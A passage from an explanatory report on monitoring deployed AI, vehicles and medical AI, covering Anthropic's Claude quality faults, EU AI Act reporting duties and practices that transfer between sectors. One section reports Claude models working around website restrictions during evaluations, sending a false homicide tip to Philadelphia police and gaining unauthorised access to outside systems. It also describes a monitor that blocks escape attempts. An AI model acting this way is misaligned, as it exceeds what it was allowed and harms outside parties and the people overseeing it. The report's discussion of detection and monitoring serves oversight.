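The first sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users had a bad experience throughout while others saw nothing wrong.

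The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

The third surfaced after engineers removed a workaround for an earlier error. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only in certain configurations, and the error could come and go depending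 on whether debugging tools were running. As in Waymo's school-bus regression, an improvement in one place exposed a weakness in older, unchanged code. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until the end of the month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

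A rough calculation shows how an average can hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 points. For that drop to be twice its random error, engineers would need about 500,000 questions before the fault and as many after it began. If they tested each group of servers separately, the gap would be 20 points, and about 40 questions per group would be enough. For the same reason, it is better to count school bus encounters than miles. Anthropic has promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

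Three separate changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 caused a similar problem, each affecting different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Willison (2026) singles out a change on 26 March that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug also cleared it at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that all three faults were resolved by 20 April.

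The underlying models had not changed, so tests of the models alone would have passed. The same reasoning supports testing a complete driving system instead of its parts. Anthropic also reset its subscribers' usage limits, a small compensation similar to the service credits in Kodiak's contract.

### Unintended actions on real websites

A user can review a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do harm before anybody reads its output. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, that Claude models had taken actions they should not have on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In most cases, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

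In one case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police had marked the tip as spam and never acted on it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

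The suspension, like taking cars off the freeway, does not repair the underlying fault. It also makes the evaluations less realistic, so Anthropic will need convincing copies of websites to test whether later models behave better.

Such events are hard to find because there are so many logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, more serious than these, in which models gained access to outside systems without permission. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. That search left out a set of transcripts with internet access, and the fourth case, from January, was not found until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two steps. A simple filter kept the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This second search found the same four cases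 and no others as severe. As with the triggers in vehicles, anything the filter missed was never reviewed.

Live monitoring avoids the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models probing or escaping their test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a runtime monitor with a simple fallback. Stopping is much easier here than on a motorway because a half-finished test rarely endangers anyone.

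### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the broadest attempt to make such monitoring compulsory. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Vehicles fall mainly under their own approval rules. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and to check that it still complies. Unlike a change control plan, this monitoring covers drift.

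Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

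The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

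The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, treats them as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products. But the amendments did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that a provider is supposed to monitor its system against, so a company could argue that it has nothing to monitor yet. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious provider would start reporting now, since it will need the procedure anyway.

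The Act leaves a larger gap for older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the main rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by August 2030. An old diagnostic model that nobody updates is especially prone to drift, yet it could stay outside these monitoring rules indefinitely.

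The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The GPT-4o update and the faults in Claude probably would not have counted as serious incidents, since neither company linked them to sufficiently serious harm. For lesser faults, customers depend on what a company chooses to publish, such as the notices on Anthropic's status page in September 2025.

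The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), records separately when the incident happened, when the provider detected it, and when the provider realised it was reportable. Other regulators could usefully copy this. A deadline that runs from awareness puts no pressure on a company with poor monitoring, but the separate dates would at least expose a gap like the 72 days in the Philadelphia case.

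In a more direct step, US officials said on the day of Anthropic's disclosure that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### Which practices carry over

Advance approval of changes would suit some vehicle software. A regulator that reviews updates could approve a plan for retraining the part that recognises traffic signs, with fixed tests and pass marks, and keep full review for changes to how a car behaves near children. The plan would have to require tests of the whole car, because Waymo's school-bus fault came from an improvement to its predictions, the sort of change that a plan might have allowed.

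Random review of ordinary decisions should carry over to all three sectors. Utah's physicians will review prescriptions that nobody complained about, while vehicle makers and AI companies mostly review events that triggered an alarm. A reviewer who watched 200 randomly chosen drives a week would seldom see a rare fault, but could notice a common one that no alarm covers.

Self-driving cars and medical AI are harder to roll back quickly than a chatbot. OpenAI could restore an old version in a day because the model runs on OpenAI's servers and users can ask their questions again. A car has to be parked first, and its old software may no longer run. In medicine, the previous model may be worse than the faulty one if the patients or scanners have changed since it was trained, so switching the tool off is often safer. That works only while the hospital still has enough staff who can do the job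 without it.

Relying on users to find faults is the practice that transfers least well to cars and medicine. Anthropic's customers helped to isolate its three faults over several weeks, during which they got bad answers and lost time. A robotaxi company cannot wait for a pedestrian to be hit before it learns of a fault, and a patient with a missed cancer has nothing to report until it is too late. Outsiders can also see less of some systems than of others. Anyone on the pavement can watch a taxi pass a school bus, but the Philadelphia police could not tell that a model had written the tip they received. The less outsiders can see, the more the company's own monitoring has to catch, and the stronger the case for a legal duty to tell the people affected.
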